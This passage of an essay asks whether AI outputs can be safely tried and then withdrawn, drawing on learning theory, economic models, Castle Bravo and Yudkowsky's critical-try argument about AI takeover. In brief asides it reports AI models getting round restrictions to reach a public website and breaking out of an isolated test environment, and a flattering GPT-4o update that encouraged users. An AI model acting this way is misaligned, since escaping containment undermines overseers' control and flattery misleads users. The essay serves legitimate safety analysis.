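3. The action avoids catastrophe with some probability μ, provided that no catastrophe has happened yet. The agent never learns μ, because in real life people see only whether a catastrophe occurred.

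The agent's chance of getting through T steps without a catastrophe is

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

One factor of zero makes the whole product zero, however good the others are. The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own. A good agent's regret should approach zero as T grows. The share of steps on which it asks for help should also approach zero, because an agent that always asks saves no one any work.

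Plaut and colleagues also assume local generalization, meaning that knowledge carries over between similar situations. If the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

Even with that assumption, the first theorem shows that in the worst case, the regret of any agent that asks the mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps approaches 1. In that case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

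The proof divides the possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is right, and knowing the right action in one section gives no clue about the next. An agent that rarely asks never learns the answer for most sections, so it has to guess. Local generalization limits how dangerous each wrong guess can be, but the agent makes very many of them.

With a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and L equal to 1, at least 9,000 sections never get a question. The agent guesses wrong in about half of these, taking some 450,000 wrong actions. Each carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 1 in 77,000.

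The second theorem is more hopeful. It applies when the mentor's policy is learnable, meaning roughly that it belongs to a known family of policies too limited to produce every possible combination of answers. The agent can then rule out policies that disagree with what the mentor does, and it mostly follows those that remain. It asks for help at random times to keep testing these policies, which makes mistakes rare. It also asks when its situation is too unlike any in which it has seen the mentor choose the action it is about to take. The remaining mistakes therefore happen only in familiar situations, where they do little harm. The total extra risk and the rate of asking then both go to zero.

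The guarantee improves very slowly, though. Leaving out constants and logarithms, after T steps in situations that take n numbers to describe, the bound on the extra risk shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the bound on the share of steps with a question shrinks like T^(−1/(4n+2)). If one number describes each situation, a million steps bring these bounds down to 1% and 10%. With ten numbers, they are still 52% and 72%, and describing a patient or a power grid takes far more than ten. The theorem therefore proves that safe learning is possible under these conditions but doesn't make it practical.

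### Heaven or Hell

The first paper is only about avoiding catastrophe, which an agent could often manage by doing nothing. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) adds the aim of earning rewards. The agent's actions can permanently close off parts of the world, and nobody ever returns it to the start.

Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the agent cannot tell in advance which is which. If it tries one to find out, it may be unable to undo the choice. Many earlier guarantees avoided the problem because they were based only on how well an agent acted in the situations it reached. An agent that had entered Hell would count as a success, because no action there was better than another. Plaut and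 colleagues instead start the agent and the mentor from the same place and compare their total rewards, so a mistake that ruins everything afterward counts in full.

Given local generalization and a learnable mentor, an agent can provably approach the mentor's average reward while asking the mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps. Surprisingly, any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in general, in the sense of the first paper, also earns high rewards in this setting, so the agent doesn't need a separate method for earning them.

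The sequel also defends local generalization. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a description by size alone would mislead the agent, and a better description would have to distinguish the two spots. The agent doesn't need that better description, but it needs some way to tell that a situation is unfamiliar. This could be hard with superhuman outputs. A new molecule may look much like a familiar drug but behave very differently, and someone who doesn't know why the old drug worked may not know which differences matter.

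### When no mentor can judge the output

Both theorems compare the agent with its mentor, so an agent with no regret can still cause a catastrophe half the time if its mentor would. Plaut and colleagues therefore think that high-stakes uses of AI should have a mentor who is almost always safe. They suggest that people should perhaps avoid applications for which no such mentor exists.

A person who doesn't understand superhuman outputs can still be a safe mentor by rejecting whatever they don't understand. The agent would then learn to reject those outputs too. It would be safe, but people would get none of the benefits of superhuman outputs.

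Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 result by Kosoy that loosens this limit. Even with a mediocre mentor, an agent can eventually do as well as possible if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. But Kosoy's proof assumes finitely many situations and finitely many hypotheses about the world. And a careful mentor will never take the best action if that means using a design the mentor can't recognize as safe.

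Another AI could act as the mentor, but people would first need reason to believe that it was almost always safe. If they tried it out to find out whether it was safe, they would face the same problem as with the outputs.

The first theorem is too pessimistic about trial and revert in one respect, because its agent learns only from the mentor. Someone who tries a design on a small scale also learns from faults and close calls that fall short of catastrophe. The trial must be small enough that the design can't cause a catastrophe. A human mentor may well be able to judge that without understanding the design, because it depends on what the output can reach. For example, an engineer who knows a building can judge what a machine inside it could affect, even if nobody can explain how the machine works.

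### Whether stakes rise with capability

Such a mentor is useful only if people keep their trials small as outputs improve, and there is reason to expect they won't. People give larger tasks to whatever has done well on small ones. If an AI runs one warehouse better than any manager could, the warehouse's owner will want it to run a hundred.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that safety measures can make this worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a death. Applied to AI, their argument has four premises:

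1. A serious failure will happen. (For AI, they suggest an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.)
2. The more powerful the AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of the AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't make AI safer. The three philosophers also find this implausible, and they offer the argument as a puzzle about which premise to give up.

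Trial and revert resembles the chalk. Each time people revert a bad output and repair the system behind it, they gain confidence and give the system more to do. If each repair leads them to use the system in ten times as many places, and a fault can hit all those places at once, a failure that would have affected 100 people would affect 10 million after five repairs. The earlier case for tenfold steps in a staged rollout assumed that harm strikes users one at a time, but CrowdStrike's faulty update hit many users at once.

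A climber who learns enough from her small falls may never have a fatal one. By the ruin arithmetic, her risk must keep shrinking fast enough for the total to stay small. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if chalk makes a single climb worse, it makes every climb worse, but this doesn't rule out her learning enough to escape. They also doubt that the risk can keep shrinking fast enough, because safety depends on fallible people and devices whose reliability has a limit, and because it takes precise aim, while almost any careless use of great power does damage. If they are right, the risk per trial stops falling at some level, as it did at 1 in 32,000 in the earlier example, and ruin eventually comes. They don't show where that level is, and a limit that allowed one failure in a million years would hardly matter.

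Cappelen and colleagues' second premise, that a higher fall does more harm, is easier to dispute. A safety net breaks that connection, and a cap on exposure works like a net. If a chip designed by a superhuman AI is installed in only 1,000 phones, it can overheat at most 1,000 phones, the same as an ordinary chip. Cappelen and colleagues concede that measures which make a fall both less likely and less harmful could be a great idea, and compare them to handles fixed to the rock. Their remaining objection is that the people and devices that maintain a net are fallible too.

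### Splitting a large task

People can also divide a large task so that no single error affects all of it. Suppose an AI design for running a power grid has a 1% chance each year of causing a blackout. If a country with ten regions uses it everywhere, the whole country has a 1% chance each year of losing power. If each region uses a different design, equally risky and independent of the others, the average number of regional blackouts stays the same, but the chance that all ten regions lose power in the same year falls to 1 in 10²⁰. A blackout in one region is also easier to handle, because the other nine can send help.

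Taleb and colleagues similarly recommend spreading exposure equally across several sources of risk. They point out that harm tends to grow faster than its cause. A person who falls ten meters is hurt more than ten times as badly as someone who falls one meter, so ten small shocks do less harm than one large one. Spreading exposure works best when the sources are unrelated, and Taleb and colleagues advise reducing total exposure when they aren't. If one AI model designed all ten grid systems, the systems might share a flaw, and the chance of a national blackout could be back near 1%.

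Some tasks also lose their point when people divide them. A country can't learn how a new national currency would work by trying it in ten separate regions. In other cases, the danger appears only when the parts are connected. A trading program may be harmless in one bank but cause a crash when every bank uses it, because all the copies sell at once.

A cap or a division therefore limits the damage from a trial, but it doesn't show that full use would be safe. To get the benefits of full use, people would have to remove the cap or division, and the first use without it may be the critical try (see *Whether lessons from weaker systems carry over*).

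### Castle Bravo

A cap also has to work when the trial doesn't go as planned. In the Castle Bravo test on March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The planners expected 6 megatons and got 15, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). The usual explanation, given in Nielsen's *Which Future?* (2026), is that lithium-7, one of two forms of lithium in the fuel, produced tritium, which fed the explosion. The designers had believed that lithium-7 would play no part.

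The planners had taken some care to limit exposure. Before each test they marked out a sector of ocean stretching 500 miles from the site, where the winds might carry dangerous fallout, and searched it for ships and aircraft. Under the rules, the sector could not include inhabited islands.

Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) argue in *Castle Bravo*, an official history, that the size of the explosion was less of a surprise than legend has it. At the task force's request, the designers at Los Alamos had calculated an upper limit on the yield, and the actual 15 megatons fell within it. The planners used the most probable yield to protect equipment and the highest possible yield to protect people. William Ogle, the head of the scientific group, allowed for more than 15 megatons when he set the distance aircraft had to keep, which may have saved lives. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet for a defense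 agency, so they had some reason to judge the planners kindly, but they cite messages sent before the test.

The cap limited the harm from the blast but not from the fallout. Radioactive debris reached three inhabited atolls within hours and overexposed about 665 islanders. It also fell on 23 Japanese fishermen whose boat was 14 miles outside the official danger area. One of them died that September of a liver illness that the radiation may have made worse. The danger area had been set up to keep foreign observers away, not to protect health. Afterward the United States made the danger area ten times as large.

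Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that Bravo's fallout would have reached the islanders' atolls even at the expected yield. They point to a later test of 7 megatons, whose cloud was 45 miles wide within ten minutes. The planners had left room for an explosion two and a half times as large as they expected, but too little for the error in the forecast of the important high winds, which was about 10 degrees and within the normal range.

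The planners' need to observe the test made the harm worse. Bravo had to stand on land because of its many instruments, so the explosion threw up pulverized reef, and the larger pieces soon fell nearby. The task force set off four of the six bombs in the series on barges, partly to reduce local fallout. Dropping the bombs from aircraft would have reduced it far more, but the planners would have lost most of the measurements they were testing for. People who try out AI outputs face the same choice when a more realistic trial would teach them more but expose more people to harm.

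Limiting one aspect of an AI system's use can leave another unlimited. OpenAI restricted who could use its long-running model, for example, but the model still found a route to a public website. More capable outputs may find more such routes, so people would need larger safety margins for superhuman outputs than for ordinary ones, and would have less experience for judging how large to make them.

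Bravo did not ruin the people who ran it, and they continued testing that spring. No cap could have protected them from another danger that physicists had considered. Nielsen recounts that in 1946 physicists investigated whether a thermonuclear explosion would ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end almost all life on Earth. They calculated that it would not, and he is glad they got this calculation right and the lithium-7 one wrong, rather than the reverse. He expects superhuman AI to speed up the discovery of such dangers, and worries most about "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap technologies that could end humanity. Limiting the number of users would give little protection against such a recipe, since one person following it could be enough.

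## Whether an output can be undone

Withdrawing a dangerous recipe does no good if even one reader has kept a copy. Most AI outputs are easier to undo, but undoing them can still take a lot of work, and it rarely repairs all the damage they did while people were using them.

### Four degrees of reversibility

Outputs differ in how much of the earlier state people can restore by withdrawing them.

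| Degree | Example | What withdrawal achieves | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technically removable | A new version of a web service | The old version runs again within minutes | A few failed requests |
| Removable at a cost | A radio chip in a million phones | A recall puts the old chip back | The bill for the recall |
| Removable, with lasting effects | Leaded gasoline | A ban ends new exposure from exhaust | The harm to people who grew up breathing it |
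| Not removable | A published design that many people have copied | The original disappears | The copies |

An output can become harder to undo as more people use it. If recalling a phone to put the old type of chip back in costs $50, a company can reverse a trial in 2,000 phones for $100,000, but reversing a release in a million phones costs $50 million. A small trial therefore limits both the harm and the cost of reversal. But it can also make a full release seem easier to reverse than it would be. Swapping the chips in 2,000 phones shows that a repair shop can do the work, but there may no longer be enough of the old chips being made for a million phones.

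Withdrawing an output also may not undo its effects. OpenAI could replace the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, but a user who had quit a job on the model's encouragement would not have got the job back. Withdrawal can also cause harm. If a hospital switches off the AI that reads its scans, it has to find radiologists the same day or patients will suffer.

An off switch provides only technical competence. Somebody must also be able to order the withdrawal and enforce it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, says that the ability to intervene combines technical competence with administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support.

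### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people tend to learn about a technology's harms too late to do much about them. Early on, they can easily change the technology but don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", he wrote, in a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

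*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) describes Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time everyone could see it, other technologies had developed around the car, so changing the car meant changing them too, which Collingridge called entrenchment.

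Trial and revert is meant to escape the dilemma by letting people learn about an output while few depend on it. It works only if people discover the harm and act on it before the output becomes entrenched. If a harm takes five years to appear and the output takes two years to become entrenched, people will discover the harm three years too late, however carefully they watch.

Collingridge thought people could not predict a new technology's effects well enough to control it in advance. He advised them to make decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and soon repair the damage, which is small. Genus and Stirling list some of his suggestions, such as keeping several technologies available and building systems from many small units instead of a few large ones.

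Croy objects that this kind of flexibility is expensive. To decide how much of it they want, people need to know how likely mistakes are and how bad they would be, which is the kind of prediction Collingridge had ruled out. Collingridge answered that people can judge how flexible a system is by looking at the system itself, without knowing what will happen to it.

Both are partly right. Suppose a city installs traffic lights run by an AI-designed system. Keeping the old system working costs $1 million a year, and rebuilding it would cost $50 million. The city can estimate both figures without knowing what might go wrong, as Collingridge said. But the old system is worth keeping only if the chance of needing it is above 2% a year, so the city also needs a rough idea of the risk, as Croy said. A rough idea may be enough, because few people would put the chance of serious trouble below 2% a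 year for a system that nobody understands.

### What it is worth to wait

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the decision to develop a natural area that nobody can restore afterward. They showed that a decision-maker who expects to learn more should be slower to take a step that can't be reversed, even if the step looks worthwhile on average. Leaving the area alone has extra value because it keeps both choices open. Economists now usually call this option value.

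Suppose the city's new traffic-light system has a 60% chance of saving $10 million and a 40% chance of losing $12 million, and that installing it means tearing out the old one. If the city installs it now, it gains $1.2 million on average. If it instead waits a year while a neighboring city tries the same system, it gives up $1 million of the possible savings but will install the system only if it works. It then gains $5.4 million on average (60% of $9 million), so the option to wait is worth the difference, $4.2 million.

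If the city can instead leave the old system in place and switch back as soon as the new one fails, it loses only $1 million if that happens. That makes starting immediately worth $5.6 million on average, slightly more than waiting.

### Gans's model

The city could wait and still learn because its neighbor didn't wait. If every city waited, none would learn anything. Whether people should delay AI therefore depends on whether anyone can learn about its harms without using it. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes, in a two-period model, that nobody can.

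1. In the first period, a regulator chooses the share x of the economy that adopts AI. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b.
2. With probability µ the AI is harmful. Each unit of adoption then also does damage d, which is larger than b.
3. If the AI is harmful, the regulator finds out before the second period with probability x. Adoption everywhere always reveals the harm, adoption in half the economy reveals it half the time, and no adoption reveals nothing.
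4. In the second period the regulator chooses again. Benefits and damage in this period count for slightly less, because the regulator multiplies them by a discount factor δ.

Suppose b = 1, d = 4, δ = 0.9 and µ = 0.35. The AI then does more harm than good on average, since 1 − 0.35 × 4 = −0.4. A regulator who could learn nothing would never allow it.

If adoption is reversible, the regulator can let everyone adopt the AI, see what happens, and withdraw it if it is harmful. The expected total is

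b − µd + δ(1 − µ)b = 1 − 1.4 + 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.185

The regulator expects to lose 0.4 in the first period. But there is a 65% chance that the AI turns out to be harmless, in which case everyone can safely use it in the second period. The expected total over both periods is positive, so the regulator should let everyone adopt the AI despite the expected first-period loss.

If adoption is irreversible, the regulator is stuck with a harmful AI in the second period too. Adoption everywhere then has an expected total of

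(1 + δ)(b − µd) = 1.9 × (−0.4) = −0.76

Adopting it in part of the economy also loses on average, so the regulator should not allow it at all.

With a 20% chance of harm, the AI is a good bet even in the short run. A reversible AI should again go everywhere. For an irreversible one, the best share is

x = 1/2 + (b − µd) / (2δµ(d − b)) ≈ 0.69

The remaining 31% of the economy gives up some benefits in the first period, but it can adopt the AI later if no harm appears and isn't stuck with the AI if harm does.

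| Chance that the AI is harmful | Best first-period adoption if reversible | Best first-period adoption if irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 69% |
| 27% | 100% | 45% |
| 35% | 100% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 0% |

In the 27% row, the regulator should let almost half the economy use the AI, even though its use can't be undone and is expected to do slightly more harm than good in the short run. The chance to learn that the AI is safe, and then extend it to everyone else, is worth that expected loss.

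These figures follow from the model's payoffs. Two formulas in Gans's January 2024 draft conflict with those payoffs, apparently because of algebra errors. The highest chance of harm at which a reversible AI is worth adopting should be (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), or about 39%. The draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which gives 61%, but adoption would already lose 0.55 on average at a 50% chance of harm. The draft's formula for partial adoption gives 94% where the payoffs give 69%. Neither error affects his main argument. The published version (Gans 2025, *Economic Policy*) also concludes that learning through use generally favors faster adoption, especially when people can reverse it.

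### What the model leaves out

Gans assumes that if an AI is harmful, the harm always becomes apparent once everyone uses it. The harm from leaded gasoline took decades to become apparent. Suppose that universal adoption reveals the harm only with probability s, and that the regulator treats the absence of visible harm as a sign that the AI is safe. With a 35% chance of harm, the expected total becomes −0.76 + 0.945s. This is negative if s is below about 80%, so the argument for trying this AI on everyone fails if more than one in five harmful AIs would go undetected through the first period.

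Reverting is also free in the model. If it cost more than about 0.59, a little over half of what the AI earns in one period, trying the AI would no longer be worthwhile in the reversible case either. The model also always has a second period, so it can't represent ruin. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of the debate, limits the argument for delay that Gans was answering to risks that don't threaten humanity's existence. Gans's reply needs the same limit.

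These omissions matter more for superhuman outputs than for ordinary ones. If no one can check an output by inspecting it, it is more likely to do harm that no one recognizes, so s will probably be lower. The model is most useful for harms that a whole society would notice, such as a sharp rise in unemployment.

### Learning that comes with time

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) makes the opposite assumption about learning, that people learn about a technology's dangers as time passes, however many of them use it. In the model, a disaster may or may not be coming. If it comes, the new technology starts doing damage in every sector that uses it, and some of those sectors can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that there won't be one.

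In the model's numerical example, the initial chance that a disaster will ever happen is 20%, and if one does happen, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Under the model's rule for updating beliefs, 20 years without a disaster lower that chance to about 8%, and 40 years lower it to about 3%. Half of the sectors that adopt the technology can't stop using it afterward, and the damage in each sector is between one and five times what the technology produces there. Sectors should therefore adopt it one after another, starting with those where it could do the least damage.

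They find that a technology that improves faster can call for slower adoption. All sectors should be using the new technology after about 40 years if its output grows by 2.6% a year, but only after almost 60 years if its output grows by 3.8% a year.

This is because damage grows along with the technology's power. If we discount future losses by 4% a year, permanent damage that starts at $1 a year and grows by 2.6% a year is equivalent to losing about $71 today. At 3.8% growth, it is equivalent to losing $500. The benefits grow too, but delaying the technology means losing only the early ones, which are small compared with the later ones.

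This result is the closest thing in economics to the worry that superhuman outputs will be both more powerful and harder to undo, but it depends heavily on the growth rate being so close to the discount rate. If the discount rate in Acemoglu and Lensman's formula is 6% instead of 4%, with everything else unchanged, the order reverses, and full adoption should take about 31 years for the slower-growing technology and 24 years for the faster one. They also show that faster growth speeds up adoption in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output. Their argument for extra caution therefore applies to powerful technologies that could do great and permanent harm, and only for people who care a good deal about the distant future.

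Gans calls this kind of learning "lab learning" because people could do it without releasing the AI. With the numbers from his example above (b = 1, d = 4, δ = 0.9 and µ = 0.35), waiting one period is worth 0.40 if the laboratory would detect 80% of harmful AIs, while letting everyone adopt the AI immediately is worth 0.185. Waiting is better as long as the laboratory would detect more than about 58% of harmful AIs.

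The two models disagree less about caution than about how well laboratories can detect harms. The Economic Policy summary expresses doubt that laboratories can assess harms such as misinformation, disruption in schools and job losses, and concludes that a pause makes sense only if people can learn about the harms during it. OpenAI's pre-release tests missed both the flattering update and the model that worked around restrictions. But a laboratory can find out that a molecule kills liver cells before anyone sells it. The detection rate probably varies across AI outputs, which suggests waiting on some and trying others.

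### Small trials

A third model is closer to what people do when they try something out. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a regulator who is uncertain about an AI system first lets the developer release it to a limited group, then uses the results to decide whether to approve a full release or order the developer to withdraw it. The paper cites a real example, Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 as a restricted release of the Claude Mythos model.

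The chance that a trial with n users produces useful information is

(n/κ)^α

Here κ is the number of users at which the trial is certain to be informative, and α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, a trial with κ/4 users has a 50% chance of being informative, and one with κ/100 users has a 10% chance. The first few users add the most to this chance. κ can be far smaller than the population, whereas in Gans's model a trial is certain to be informative only if everyone adopts.

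This difference greatly affects the value of trial and revert. Consider a trial on 5% of the economy, with the same illustrative numbers and a 35% chance of harm. On Gans's assumptions, it would reveal the harm only 5% of the time. The regulator would still be too worried to expand afterward, so the trial would lose 0.02 and achieve nothing. If the trial were certain to reveal the harm, it would be worth much more.

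| First-period choice | Expected total if reversible | Expected total if irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt everywhere | 0.19 | −0.76 |
| Try on 5%, harm shows up 5% of the time | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| Try on 5%, harm always shows up | 0.57 | 0.52 |

Reversibility makes little difference when a small trial is informative, because only 5% of the economy is stuck with a harmful AI. For example, a few thousand phones will reveal that a chip overheats. But some harms appear only at scale. If an AI puts people out of work, a town where 5% of firms use it may see no rise in unemployment. In such cases, whether it makes sense to try the AI at all depends on whether it can be undone.

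Guerreiro and colleagues make two assumptions that favor trials. They treat the harm in the first period as equal to the long-run harm plus a random error that averages zero, so a trial is as likely to overstate the danger as to understate it. When harms build up slowly, though, trials nearly always understate the danger. They also assume that the developer can withdraw the AI after the trial. If a release can't be reversed, they give the second period no weight, so there is no later decision for a trial to inform. This seems too strong. In the last row of the table, the people in the trial can never go back, but what they learn still protects the other 95%.

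In his commentary *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) also recommends small experiments that reveal harms while people can still limit the damage, and changes to institutions and infrastructure that would make AI adoption easier to reverse. His practical advice is closer to a staged rollout than to his own model, in which it is always best for either everyone or no one to adopt a reversible AI.

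### The retirement of GPT-4o

Reversibility depends on the users, although the models treat it as a fixed number. OpenAI's attempt to retire GPT-4o is an example. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying customers could keep it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on February 13, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

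Someone who agrees with Collingridge could point out that OpenAI took six months to switch the model off, even though it owned the model, ran it on machines it controlled and needed nobody's permission. The delay came about because some users had become attached to the model. Withdrawing it could also do harm. Stephanie Johnson, a psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that losing the model could cause some users grief like that of losing a friend.

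The withdrawal was also incomplete, because OpenAI made no change at the time to its API, the service through which other programs use its models. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some users were trying to use GPT-4o to train their own version of it. A company can't take back what a model has already written, even if it never publishes the model itself.

The opposite reading is that OpenAI succeeded and took six months because it wasn't in a hurry. Users had asked for time to move their work to other models. Meanwhile, OpenAI used their feedback to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and let people adjust how warm the models were, and most users switched models. In April 2025, when OpenAI judged a version of GPT-4o to be harmful, it replaced that version in about a day.

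The 0.1% figure understates users' attachment to GPT-4o. After August only paying customers could choose the model, but the percentage apparently covers all users. If one user in twenty pays, 0.1% of all users is 2% of those who had the choice. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that 0.1% could be about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The number may well be higher, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025.

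The second reading fits the facts better, but it is only partly reassuring. People could give up GPT-4o because GPT-5.2 was available and did most of the same things. Nobody has tried to make hundreds of millions of people give up AI assistants altogether. A harmful model that people loved, with no good substitute, would be much harder to withdraw than GPT-4o, and the people it influenced most might fight hardest to keep it.

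### Whether stronger outputs are harder to undo

Progress in AI improves reversibility in one respect, because an old model is easier to withdraw once a new one has replaced it. But critics of trial and revert expect more capable outputs to be harder to undo, and they are probably right about some kinds of output.

Published knowledge is one kind of output that is hard to undo. People keep and copy useful ideas, so a better idea is harder to take back. If 100 people see a mediocre design and each has a 1% chance of keeping a copy, there is a 37% chance that no copy survives after the owner withdraws it. If the design is good enough that each person has a 10% chance, the chance that no copy survives is about 1 in 38,000. OpenAI found this out when its model posted a better training method and other contestants adopted it. A superhuman design will attract more interest than most, and people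 can copy it without understanding why it works.

Dependence on AI also grows as its quality improves. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools may be unable to give up language models even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. According to a research summary from MIT, this could get worse as AI agents improve, because people who can rely on a very good AI may sharply reduce their own learning, which then erodes the knowledge they share. The loss is smaller in professions with mandatory training, and smaller still if AI adds new knowledge of its own.

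Suppose a country with 100 radiologists lets AI read all its scans and stops training new ones. If 5% of the radiologists leave each year, about 60 remain after ten years, and most of them are out of practice. The country can still switch the AI off in a second, but it would need many years to train 40 replacements. A mediocre AI would not have caused this problem, because the country would have kept training and using radiologists.

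People also give up more when they withdraw a better output. If an AI-designed system makes a power grid 1% cheaper to run, the grid's owner will drop it at the first sign of trouble. If it makes the grid 30% cheaper to run and factories have moved to the region for the low prices, the owner will tolerate a good deal of harm before dropping it, and will look for reasons to doubt the evidence of harm. Reverting is technically as easy in the second case as in the first, but less likely to happen.

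Outputs that spread by themselves are the hardest to remove, because any copies left behind will multiply again. If the number of copies of a program doubles every day, destroying 90% of them sets it back by little more than three days. Greater capability makes removal harder if it helps the program hide or find new machines. It doesn't create this problem for most outputs, such as radio chips, because they don't copy themselves.

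Software that stays on its owner's machines is the clearest exception to the critics' rule. A company can cut off access to a very capable model as quickly as to a weak one, provided that the model hasn't copied itself elsewhere and that the company notices in time. Those conditions matter, because OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment in 2026. But if a model remains contained, whether it can be withdrawn depends more on how people deliver its services than on how capable it is. Once its owner publishes the same model for anyone to download, it can't be withdrawn.

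AI might also make outputs easier to undo. Suppose fifty programs rely on an AI-written component that turns out to be faulty. Replacing it could take human engineers months, while AI agents might rewrite all fifty programs in a day. That would weaken the entrenchment Collingridge described, at least in software. But if no human can check the new versions, each needs its own trial, and the faulty component may have to keep running until those trials are over.

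Much of the loss of reversibility therefore comes from choices people make around an output, such as publishing it, letting old skills disappear or scrapping the system it replaced. They can find out how much reversibility they have lost without waiting for a disaster. A hospital that has its doctors read scans without AI one day a month will learn whether they still can. If they are much slower or make many more mistakes, the hospital knows that it can no longer rely on switching the AI off as a safeguard, and it can start training people while the AI is still in use.

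## Whether lessons from weaker systems carry over

A hospital can rehearse switching off its AI as often as it likes, but each rehearsal is about the AI it has now. People who rely on trial and revert hope that what they learn from this year's systems will still hold for next year's stronger ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about superhuman AI for two decades, argues that these lessons will fall short exactly when a mistake is fatal. His fullest recent statement of the argument is *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, an essay from May 4, 2026. (ASI, or artificial superintelligence, means AI far smarter than people.)

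### What makes a try critical

The critical try is the first use of AI powerful enough that people could not recover from a failure. Most outputs could not cause such a failure. If a radio chip designed by a superhuman AI turns out badly, the phone maker pays for a recall and tries another design. The term applies to an AI that could take control from people and keep it, or to an output that could do damage on that scale.

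A critical try is different from a deadline. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay illustrates the difference with an asteroid heading for Earth. If people have time to send several missions to deflect it, they can learn from each one that fails. But if their only defense is a shield close to Earth, they find out whether it works when the asteroid arrives, too late to build another.

In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith ties the idea of a first critical try to a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly an AI's ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tries. Until an AI has this ability, people are safe from a takeover even if an AI wants one, but after that their safety depends on what the AI chooses to do. Carlsmith adds that people won't necessarily know when an AI has gained this ability.

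A try can be critical without being dangerous. Carlsmith points out that anyone who sips from a new bottle of water is making a critical try, since the water could be poisoned, but hardly anyone should worry. People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time. The moon landing worked because engineers had practiced under less dangerous but similar enough conditions. Another commenter notes that both sides in a war get only one try, and one of them usually wins.

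The danger of a critical try therefore depends on how well lessons from weaker systems transfer. For a single fix, we can measure transfer by dividing the share of faults the fix removes from the stronger system by the share it removed from the weaker one. If a training method stops 80% of one model's lies and 60% of its successor's, three quarters of the benefit has carried over. Transfer can be negative if the method teaches the successor to lie better.

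### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky's conclusion concerns alignment, which means giving an AI aims that people can safely let it pursue. His argument has five premises.

1. People can learn only from experiments that they survive, so they must experiment on AI that is too weak to kill everyone.
2. The dangerous case involves AI that is strong enough. It differs from every safe experiment in at least that respect, and probably in many others.
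3. Lessons can fail when conditions change, even if engineers understand the system well.
4. People understand AI much less well than engineers understand machines, and the change in conditions will be much larger.
5. If the lessons fail in the dangerous case, nobody gets to try again.

Success in safe experiments therefore gives little assurance about the dangerous case. The first premise is close to true by definition, and the fifth makes the try critical. Most of the dispute is about the third and fourth.

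Yudkowsky supports the third with the Mars Observer, a probe that NASA launched in September 1992 at a cost of $813 million. NASA lost contact with it 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapors leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines over eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers can put a probe in a vacuum chamber, but they can't make it weightless for eleven months on Earth. They knew the relevant physics and chemistry, and they had earlier probes to learn from. Yudkowsky says this knowledge wasn't enough, though without it the probe would have failed much sooner.

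His other Mars example is about reverting. Engineers could correct faults in the Viking 1 lander after launch by sending it new software by radio. On November 11, 1982, after the lander had worked on Mars for six years, they sent an update to stop its battery from draining too far. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, so nobody could undo this one, and NASA never regained contact.

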